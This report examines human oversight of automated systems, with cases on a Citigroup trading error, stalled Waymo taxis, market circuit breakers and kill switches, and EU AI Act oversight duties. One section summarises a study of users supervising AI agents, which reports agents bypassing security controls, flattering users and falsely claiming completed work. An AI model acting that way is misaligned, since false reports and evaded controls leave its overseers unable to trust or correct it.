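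A good aid can still reduce the total number of missed events, even if it makes people much less likely to catch the ones it misses. Suppose the two rates in these results held for all events, and people acted on every correct prompt. If the aid missed a fraction m of events, people using it would detect 1 − 0.41m of the total, which is more than the 97 per cent they would detect without it as long as m is below about 7 per cent.

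The best evidence on loss of skill comes from pilots. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed. These findings support Bainbridge's argument about knowledge more strongly than her argument about manual control, and they suggest that an hour of hand-flying would not be enough practice.

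### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker approved an order more than 7,000 times too large. Two British regulators investigated, and most of the details below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The trader was a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the order could not go to market without their approval.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The spreadsheet tool that could have assembled the basket was not working, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. That system had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

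The trader checked the size, but in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible at a time. Reading them all would have taken 40 screens and, at two seconds each, about 24 minutes. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss together with one click. One soft block concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the figure. The trader chose to override the soft warnings rather than cancel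 everything. A final box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancel part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejects part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspend part of it during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
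| The rest stays active until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

An execution algorithm sold shares worth $1.4 billion in 13 countries before the trader cancelled the order. The total would have been far higher if the algorithm had not been designed to spread the sale over the day. A broad index of European shares fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

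Other teams were supposed to monitor such orders. The team that normally did so was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and passed none of them on. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A third team, whose software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, sent an email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trading had ended, and followed up four hours later.

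The trader found the mistake first. At 09:07 a separate risk screen showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30.

The trader had the authority to intervene throughout, and a button marked "Cancel all", but at first did not notice or understand the mistake, partly because one figure seemed to confirm it and the warnings buried it. This does not excuse approving a box that showed $196 billion. The wrong sign on the risk screen caught the trader's attention when 711 warnings had not, which fits Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

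Automatic controls cancelled, rejected or suspended orders worth about 94 per cent of the basket, while the trader's two approvals stopped none. According to the FCA, a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013, and the London desk added one of $4 billion within two weeks of the incident.

### Driverless taxis at dark traffic lights

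On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco tested a different arrangement, in which a few people in an office help hundreds of driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, the car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and stays put until the worker answers.

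The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest.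 Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. The agency says city records understate the disruption because staff were too busy to write everything down.

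The dispatchers had noticed and understood the problem, but they could not control the cars. Firefighters can take over a stalled car if Waymo releases it to them, but they first have to reach someone at the company, and the hotline was as overloaded as the desk that answered the cars. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a city hearing in March 2026 at which officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the taxis. Waymo apologised, and according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both sides agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

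Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, some of the taxis were blocking one another. Clearing them might have required moving certain cars first, which is difficult for remote staff who deal with each car separately. Their job of answering one car's question at a time is much narrower than the one Shneiderman imagined in 2020, in which regional centres would manage the flow of thousands of cars as air traffic control does.

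### How many people a fleet needs

Simple arithmetic explains how a system that worked at noon could fail by evening. The average number of people busy answering requests is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Take 800 cars, about the size of Waymo's fleet in the area, and assume for illustration that each request takes 20 seconds.

| Each car sends a request | Requests per hour | People busy on average |
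|---|---|---|
| once an hour | 800 | about 4 |
| every 15 minutes | 3,200 | about 18 |
| every five minutes | 9,600 | about 53 |

In practice the company would need somewhat more staff than this, because requests arrive in bunches. A small team can serve a large fleet on an ordinary day, when the cars' problems are mostly unrelated, but a power cut causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

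Suppose ten people are on duty, each answer takes 20 seconds, and each car can drive for five minutes after an answer before it needs another. Ten people can answer 1,800 requests an hour, so each of 800 cars gets one answer about every 27 minutes. Each car therefore drives for five minutes and then stands still for nearly 22, almost all of it spent waiting for someone to be free. At any moment about 150 cars are moving and 650 are blocking the road or standing at the kerb.

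The company could hire more people, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. If requests were reduced to one every half-hour, the original ten could handle the work. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It told the commission that it can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and that a sudden rise in requests sets off an internal alert. Whether fewer confirmations are safe depends on how often a remote worker had stopped a car from making a mistake, and regulators could ask Waymo for that number.

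### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who had little control over a failure may still be blamed for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company that built it. Her main examples are the accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the crew stalled the aircraft.

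A death in Arizona in 2018 partly fits her account. One of Uber's experimental driverless cars struck and killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver deserved some of the blame. They also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive during long, uneventful trips, a problem Mackworth had measured 70 years earlier.

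Operators do not always take the blame, so Elish's idea is more useful as a warning than as a prediction. Regulators named the Citigroup trader's typing mistake as the immediate cause but fined the firm a total of £61.6 million for its weak controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about them since 2018.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee these systems. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias, and that the policies themselves do harm. A promise that a person will check the results makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and for everyone to accept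 it, and the agency can later blame the person who did the checking.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the task at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed supervisors can do their job, before the public reviews the plan. He does not want agencies to remove the supervisor and change nothing else. His proposal reverses the usual burden of proof. Its weak point is that the evidence would often come from short experiments, while skill and attention may take years to decline. Still, Citigroup could have learned from even a short experiment that traders would not read 711 warnings.

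### Why air traffic controllers coped

People have kept aircraft safe when automation failed, and this is the strongest reply to this pessimism. British controllers used manual handovers to do this in September 2026. Two months later, American controllers and crews landed nearly 3,500 aircraft while radio and radar were unreliable across most of the country.

These successes fit Bainbridge's argument better than they refute it. She held that automation gives supervisors a task that only someone still controlling the process can do. Air traffic controllers still direct aircraft on every shift, so they keep their skill. When a system fails, they lose some information but already know where each aircraft is and what they have told its crew.

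Controllers can also reduce their workload by holding aircraft on the ground and admitting fewer to each sector. Waymo's remote workers could not limit requests until the company suspended the service, almost an hour after the surge began. Controllers also fail when they lack enough staff or working equipment, as the collision over Überlingen showed.

If future software chose headings and altitudes and controllers only watched, we could infer little from the record of 2026 about how well they could take over. Metzger and Parasuraman tested something close to this in an earlier study, in which pilots chose their own routes and controllers monitored them. When traffic was heavy, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts than when they directed the aircraft themselves.

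### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents give many office workers a version of the control-room operator's job. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 4,367 posts that described an agent doing a task in a way the user had not expected or wanted, and sorted these failures into 23 categories. They then asked 73 experienced users to read short descriptions of five categories each and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

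Users tended to expect the categories they rated as more serious to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Users rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.2 out of 5, and thought it would be hard to catch. Flattery was easy to notice, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

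These ratings are opinions about written scenarios, not measurements of which failures people caught. Only 14 to 17 users rated each category, and some may have judged a failure to be serious because it sounded hard to notice. Mittal and colleagues also found that people who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not. This may be because experience teaches users what to look for, or because users know only about the failures they caught.

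Unlike a chemical plant, an agent can also mislead its supervisor by reporting something it has not done. About 10 per cent of the failures in the posts were of this kind, such as an agent claiming to have updated 15 files when it had updated 14. A user who relies on the agent's summary has no reason to look further. One participant had learned to ignore the summary and inspect the code changes every time. This is sensible, but it takes time, and another user complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone.

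## Automatic limits, stops and the rules that require them

A faulty program can do its damage in a second, before someone who needs a minute to understand the fault can stop it. Markets therefore also rely on automatic controls, which act at four points between a trader's program and the market as a whole.

| Control | Who runs it | What sets it off | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Broker or trading firm | An order breaks a limit on price, size or total exposure | Orders that pass one by one but do harm together |
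| Kill switch | Trading firm, broker or exchange | A person's decision or a preset loss | Positions the firm already holds |
| Price band | Exchanges, for one security at a time | The price moves too far from its recent average | Slow falls, and effects on related securities |
| Market-wide halt | All exchanges together | A share index falls too far in one day | The reason for the fall |

People still choose the limits, but they choose them in advance, when they have time to think.

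### Checks before an order is sent

Before 2010, some American brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange in the broker's name, bypassing the broker's own checks. A faulty customer program could leave the broker with debts to pay. The SEC ended this practice with its market access rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule applies both to brokers that trade directly on an exchange and to those that give customers access.

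The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires brokers to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. Each year the broker must review these checks, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The duty falls on the broker whose market access is used to place the order, so an order from an AI agent has to pass the same checks as one from a person.

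The rule sets no numerical limits. A limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small broker, so each firm sets its own, and a firm that dislikes interruptions may set its limits too high to have any effect. A legal duty to have limits also does not guarantee that they work. The rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital's limit could not stop its faulty router.

European rules are more detailed. Since January 2018, Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, has required firms that trade by algorithm to keep their systems resilient and prevent mistaken orders. A technical standard known as RTS 6 lists the checks they must make:

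- a price collar, which blocks orders too far from the current price
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum number of shares or contracts for each order
- a limit on the number of messages a firm sends to the exchange
- a limit on how many times a strategy may repeat before a person has to switch it on again

A limit on repetition could have stopped Knight's router early, since it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete.

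National regulators and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' use of these checks in 2024, two years after a mistaken order by Citigroup caused a crash in Nordic shares. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had built the checks into their trading, but that their practices varied and were not always robust.

The guidance in the briefing is not binding, but it addresses several weaknesses that Citigroup's order exposed. Under it, traders should not be able to override a hard block without a thorough review of the limit, even if someone else consents. A soft block should make the trader do something deliberate, such as typing the order again, whereas Citigroup's trader could dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click. Firms should check the whole order as well as its slices. If an algorithm cut a $444 billion order into $1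 million slices, each slice would fall below a $5 million limit.

ESMA counts trading as algorithmic even if a person approves the order after a program sets its price, size or timing, so an investment firm cannot avoid the rules by adding human approval. Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change, and ESMA suggests treating the retraining of a machine-learning model as one. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change.

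### Kill switches and gaps in the American rules

RTS 6 also requires firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders at every exchange. ESMA expects a firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm to be able to stop it without the supplier's consent. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team must monitor trading in real time. The independent team helps because the trader may lose money by stopping the algorithm.

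A kill switch works quickly, but it cancels useful orders along with harmful ones. Suppose a market maker has bought 50,000 shares and its algorithm is gradually selling them. The switch cancels those sell orders too, so the firm keeps the unsold shares and loses money if the price falls. Staff therefore need clear guidance on when to use it.

American regulators have imposed less detailed duties on trading firms. Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and operators of other central systems to test their technology, keep backups and report failures. After a major disruption, they must aim to restore the most critical systems within two hours and other trading systems by the next business day. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but dropped the proposal in 2025.

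The CFTC tried to go further in 2015 by proposing Regulation AT, which would have made more trading firms register, required controls at several stages and obliged firms to keep their source code available to the regulator. Firms objected that the code was among their most valuable secrets. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles for futures exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, apply pre-trade checks to every electronic order, and promptly tell the CFTC about serious disruptions.

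These principles let an exchange update its controls as technology changes, without waiting for a new regulation. But an exchange can check only what a firm does on its own market, so a firm that builds up large positions on several exchanges may pass the checks at each one.

### Price bands on a single share

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges first tried pausing trading in a share once its price had moved too far. In April 2013 they began replacing this system with price bands, which prevent trades outside a set range. The arrangement is called the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan.

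The price band is centred on a reference price, the average price of trades in the previous five minutes. It extends 5 per cent either side for most large companies and some funds, and 10 per cent for most other securities. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state". This ends if buyers accept or sellers cancel all the offers at that price within 15 seconds. Otherwise, the share's home exchange declares a five-minute trading pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

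Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a share can fall but not how far. Suppose a share loses 1 per cent a minute, with trades spread evenly. Its five-minute average stays about 2.5 per cent above the current price. The reference price changes only when the new average is at least 1 per cent away from the old one, so the gap can grow by about another percentage point. The share therefore loses about a quarter of its value in half an hour without reaching the 5 per cent band.

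### Halting the whole market

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Today's version compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

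If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the 7, 13 and 20 per cent thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800 today. The first two can each halt trading only once a day.

Stopping every exchange together prevents orders from moving to a venue with fewer buyers, as they may have done in 2010. It also prevents people with good reasons to trade from doing so, so the thresholds are much further from normal prices than those for a single share. The EU has no halt that covers all its exchanges. MiFID II requires each exchange to be able to pause trading but lets it choose its own thresholds.

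### The morning of 1,278 pauses

Price bands had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015, when a worldwide sell-off reached New York. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff research note, reports that E-mini futures hit their own 5 per cent limit before the share market opened. SPY, the main S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 per cent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. In the first 15 minutes, shares in more than a fifth of the companies in the index fell at least 10 per cent below their previous close.

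Exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), 1,058 of these pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, but 80 per cent of all exchange-traded products had none. A public comment letter to the SEC, *Market Structure Risks Revealed in August 2015*, notes that exchanges halted trading in one fund 11 times, even though it held shares chosen for low volatility.

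A market maker usually prices an exchange-traded fund by adding up the value of the shares it holds. On the morning of 24 August 2015, many of those shares had no current price on their home exchange. The New York Stock Exchange opens some shares by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. In the opening minutes, the number of fund shares bid for or offered near the best price was more than 90 per cent below normal. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' trading pauses to a surge in trading combined with this withdrawal of bids and offers.

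Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump* that a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also fell well below the value of its holdings, though it held no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

The pauses also slowed the recovery. Nadig reports that 60 per cent of them came while prices were rising from their lows, because the bands restrict rises as well as falls. Some exchanges also limited how far the price could move in the auction that ended a pause. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that such limits on NYSE Arca left many orders unfilled. If each reopening could raise the price by at most 5 per cent, a fund worth $50 that had fallen to $35 would need eight five-minute pauses, or 40 minutes, to get back to $50.

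Meanwhile, the market-wide halt did not trigger, although the shares in the S&P 500 had fallen by about 8 per cent at their latest traded prices. The published index mostly used prices from each share's home exchange, and it used Friday's closing price for shares that had not yet opened there. It therefore showed a fall of only 5.2 per cent, below the 7 per cent threshold for a halt. Out-of-date data prevented the halt, much as missing data had made a warning useless at Citigroup. A halt might not have helped, because SPY was back above its opening price by 9:40 and a 15-minute stop would have interrupted the recovery.

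The exchanges then changed the rules. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent, describes the main changes. Trading now resumes after a pause only once the home exchange has held an auction. If buy and sell orders do not balance, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range of possible prices. An earlier change to how the opening reference price is set had already cut the number of pauses significantly.

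Evidence on whether the bands calm the market is mixed. In the same order, the exchanges reported that they had cancelled fewer trades since the bands began. They also cited an analysis by SEC economists, which found under some methods but not others that the bands reduced brief, extreme price swings compared with the earlier pauses. Another staff study, among the SEC's *White Papers*, suggests that the bands did not reduce clearly erroneous trades. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) found that the earlier pauses on NASDAQ helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and spreads were higher afterwards.

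The bands prevent trades like the most absurd ones of the Flash Crash, such as shares sold for a penny, because the exchanges reject prices that far outside the range, but the bands cannot ensure that anyone will be willing to buy.

### Whether a limit attracts the price

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 and abandoned it three days later. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On the first day the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached the 5 per cent threshold within about a quarter of an hour of opening. When trading resumed, the index fell to the 7 per cent threshold in about two minutes, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

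Critics said the thresholds had made the selling worse. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had theorized in 1994 that investors who fear a halt sell early, while they still can, and that this selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A simple calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose an investor can save s by selling gradually, but will lose c if a halt comes first. If the probability of a halt is q, selling at once is better when

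q × c > s

If selling gradually saves 0.2 per cent of the order's value and being shut out until the next day would cost 2 per cent, the investor should sell at once if q, the probability of being shut out, exceeds 10 per cent. If the halt lasted 15 minutes and would cost only 0.4 per cent, q would have to exceed 50 per cent. As the price nears the threshold, q rises for everyone, and each early sale raises it further for the others.

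By this reasoning, China's second threshold was especially risky because it closed the market for the day and was only two percentage points beyond the first. In the United States, the second threshold is six points beyond the first and triggers only another 15-minute halt.

An earlier American case looks similar. On 27 October 1997, exchanges halted trading for half an hour when the Dow Jones index had fallen by 350 points. Less than half an hour after trading resumed, the index had fallen to the 550-point threshold that closed the market for the day. Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) found that traders had hurried to act before the closure. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can raise volatility, which makes the market more likely to reach the breaker's threshold, even if nobody panics.

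David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007), however, found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction instead of being locked out of trading. As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 triggered the 7 per cent halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. It did not fall by 13 per cent on any of those days, though it closed 12 per cent down on the 16th. A working group of exchanges and other market firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but the exchanges were judging a system they run.

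None of these crashes can prove or rule out a magnet effect, because nobody can observe the same day without the threshold. An index that has fallen by 6.5 per cent on bad news will often reach 7 per cent anyway. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016, including weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 16 March 2020 the American halt came within seconds of the opening, so a magnet effect had almost no time to develop. The Spanish and Chinese cases are consistent with the calculation above, since a short pause gives investors less reason to rush than a closure does. The magnet effect is therefore probably real, but its strength depends on how long the stop lasts and how close the next threshold is.

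### A market-wide stop for AI agents

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets would need a similar safeguard against AI agents. She said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do.

Her reason was that she expects the financial system to operate more autonomously, "at scale and speed". She gave no figures, but an agent that proposed one order a second, for example, would make 23,400 proposals in an American trading day. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, ten people would have to work without a break to keep up with the agent. A shopper who asks an agent to refill the fridge also gains little if they must approve every item.

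She acknowledged that firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but said this could change quickly. Agents might respond in the same way to the same trigger, or drift from the goals people gave them. She therefore wanted regulators to ask whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain the agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm used its models properly.

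Breeden presented three possible safeguards as questions for the Bank's simulations, not as proposals:

- markets resilient enough to cope with the agents
- agents whose objectives include public goals as well as profit
- guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown

She did not say what would trigger a market-wide stop, who would operate it or whether it would apply to everyone or only to AI agents. Stopping only the agents could help or harm. Suppose agents want to sell 600 shares and buy 400, while everyone else wants to sell 400 and buy 300. Sell orders exceed buy orders by 300, and stopping the agents cuts the gap to 100. Now suppose the agents want to sell 300 and buy 400, while everyone else wants to sell 700 and buy 300. The gap is still 300, but stopping the agents widens it to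 400.

Whoever operated the stop would therefore need to know which orders came from agents and whether those agents were mostly buying or selling. European and British rules already require firms to mark orders that involve an algorithm, but the mark does not distinguish an AI agent from a simple program that splits an order into smaller ones. A stop in London would also have little effect on agents trading related securities in New York.

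Breeden listed other open questions about payments, such as how a customer consents to a series of purchases and who pays when an agent makes a mistake. She also asked whether banks and other important firms needed stronger ways to recover from cyberattacks. They might have to keep completely separate backup systems, which would avoid the kind of common-mode failure that stopped both of NATS's computers in 2023, or one bank might take over another's basic services during a disruption.

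Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden was more cautious, saying that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability "may be needed" and that the Bank was exploring the issue with experts from finance, technology companies and universities.

### Approving air traffic systems before use

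Air traffic regulators do more to examine a system before anyone relies on it. In Britain and the EU, controllers need personal licences and their employer needs a certificate. The employer must also assess the safety of every change to its equipment, procedures or staffing and notify the regulator. If the regulator decides to review a change, the employer cannot put it into service without approval. In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and oversees its safety, through separate offices.

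A safety assessment starts by identifying what could go wrong, such as a radar display showing an aircraft in the wrong place. Engineers estimate how serious each hazard is, decide how rare it has to be, and collect evidence that the system meets that target. For example, an earlier European standard, ESARR 4, allowed air traffic management to contribute directly to no more than 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours.

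No trial could demonstrate such a rate in advance. If accidents happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need at least 3/λ hours without an accident:

3 / 0.0000000155 ≈ 194 million flight hours

Aircraft fly somewhat less than 20 million hours a year in European airspace, so the trial would take about a decade. Regulators therefore also look at how engineers built the software. They expect a written requirement for each function, tests that trace back to it and stricter checks where a fault could do more harm. This is hard to do for a machine-learning model, because its behaviour comes from data and nobody wrote a requirement for each response.

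The approach also doesn't address disruption, as the British failures showed. A system can meet a target for accidents by stopping safely. NATS's flight-planning software stopped safely in 2023, but the failure still disrupted hundreds of thousands of journeys. Regulators need a separate standard for how much traffic the fallback must handle.

### Road signals under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates certain uses of AI as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Trading algorithms are not on the Act's high-risk list, as ESMA confirms, though the EU reviews the list every year. They are still under human oversight, because RTS 6 already requires firms to monitor them and to have a kill switch. Air traffic control is not on the list either, but the Act requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take its high-risk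 requirements into account.

The duties for road traffic were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

These duties will not cover every traffic light. A fixed-time signal is not AI under the Act, because people wrote all its rules. A controller that has learned its own timings is AI, but a city might argue that it is not a safety component, because it only reduces delay while the separate conflict monitor keeps people safe. However, the Act also counts a part as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety. A controller that kept pedestrians waiting so long that they crossed on red might meet that test, even if it never gave two conflicting streams a green light at the same time.

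The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and halt it in a safe state. Under the Act, they should also remain aware of automation bias. A city that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

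A stop button for automated traffic lights would have to switch them to a fixed timetable or to flashing, because turning them off would not make the junction safe. The city would need to keep that timetable up to date even if it seldom used it. Control room staff responsible for hundreds of junctions could not check each change of lights, so they would have to rely on alarms and performance records to decide when to intervene.

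## Who sets the goals, who answers and who pays

Limits and stop buttons reduce the harm when an automated system goes wrong, but they don't determine what the system should aim for, who must explain and repair a failure, or who bears the loss. These roles often fall to different people. In a city, the council may decide to give buses priority, an engineer has to explain why the lights failed, and the people stuck in traffic lose time.

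### What a traffic signal counts

Suppose a traffic light can let either the main road or the side street go first, and the other waits another 20 seconds. The main road has eight cars carrying 12 people. The side street has two cars carrying three people and a bus carrying 40.

| Who waits | Total vehicle delay | Total personal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Side street | 3 × 20 = 60 seconds | 43 × 20 = 860 seconds |
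| Main road | 8 × 20 = 160 seconds | 12 × 20 = 240 seconds |

A signal that minimises total delay to vehicles gives the main road the green, while one that minimises total delay to people gives it to the side street. Both would give it to the main road only if the bus on the side street carried fewer than nine people.

The difference is clearer with pedestrians. If 30 people are waiting to cross the main road and the side street is empty, holding them for 20 seconds adds 600 person-seconds of delay but no vehicle delay. If the signal is set to minimize only vehicle delay, letting them cross sooner does not improve its result, so they may wait until a rule requires a crossing phase.

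Minimizing the total delay to people requires better data than minimizing the total delay to vehicles, because a wire loop in the road registers a bus but not its passengers. The city has to assume an average number of passengers or use ticket records. Minimizing either total can also be unfair to a lone driver. If eight cars arrive on the main road every 20 seconds, a signal that looks only 20 seconds ahead will never stop them for one car on the side street. Cities prevent this by setting a maximum wait, even if it sometimes increases the total delay.

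A city can't use measurements to determine which of these aims is right. A council usually sets a broad policy, such as bus priority, and an engineer or supplier turns it into numbers in the software. Residents can time a red light, but they can't see those numbers unless the city publishes them.

### Speed as an exchange's choice

An exchange makes a similar choice when it sets its rules for matching orders. Under price-time priority, the earliest order at the best price trades first. Some futures markets instead divide a trade among the orders at the best price in proportion to their size. If a buyer wants 100 contracts and two sellers each offer 100 at the same price, time priority gives the whole sale to the earlier seller, while proportional sharing gives each seller 50. Sharing makes speed less valuable, but it encourages traders to place larger orders than they want filled.

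In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued that exchanges create a wasteful race by handling orders one at a time. Suppose a market maker is offering 100 shares at $20.01 when a price change in another market makes them worth $20.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer, while four other firms try to buy the shares. If all five are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in five. The market maker's average loss is

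0.8 × 100 × $0.09 = $7.20

Market makers cover such losses by widening their spreads, so ordinary investors pay for them. Budish and his colleagues studied price gaps between E-mini futures and the S&P 500 fund SPY. Between 2005 and 2011, as firms spent heavily on speed, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to seven, but the typical profit available to the fastest firm hardly changed.

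They proposed frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then match them at a single price, as in the specialist's call auctions. Orders that arrived in the same interval would have equal priority. In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it missed the deadline, the four buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price close to $20.10. A firm that was a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals could benefit from its speed only when news arrived in the last thousandth of an interval.

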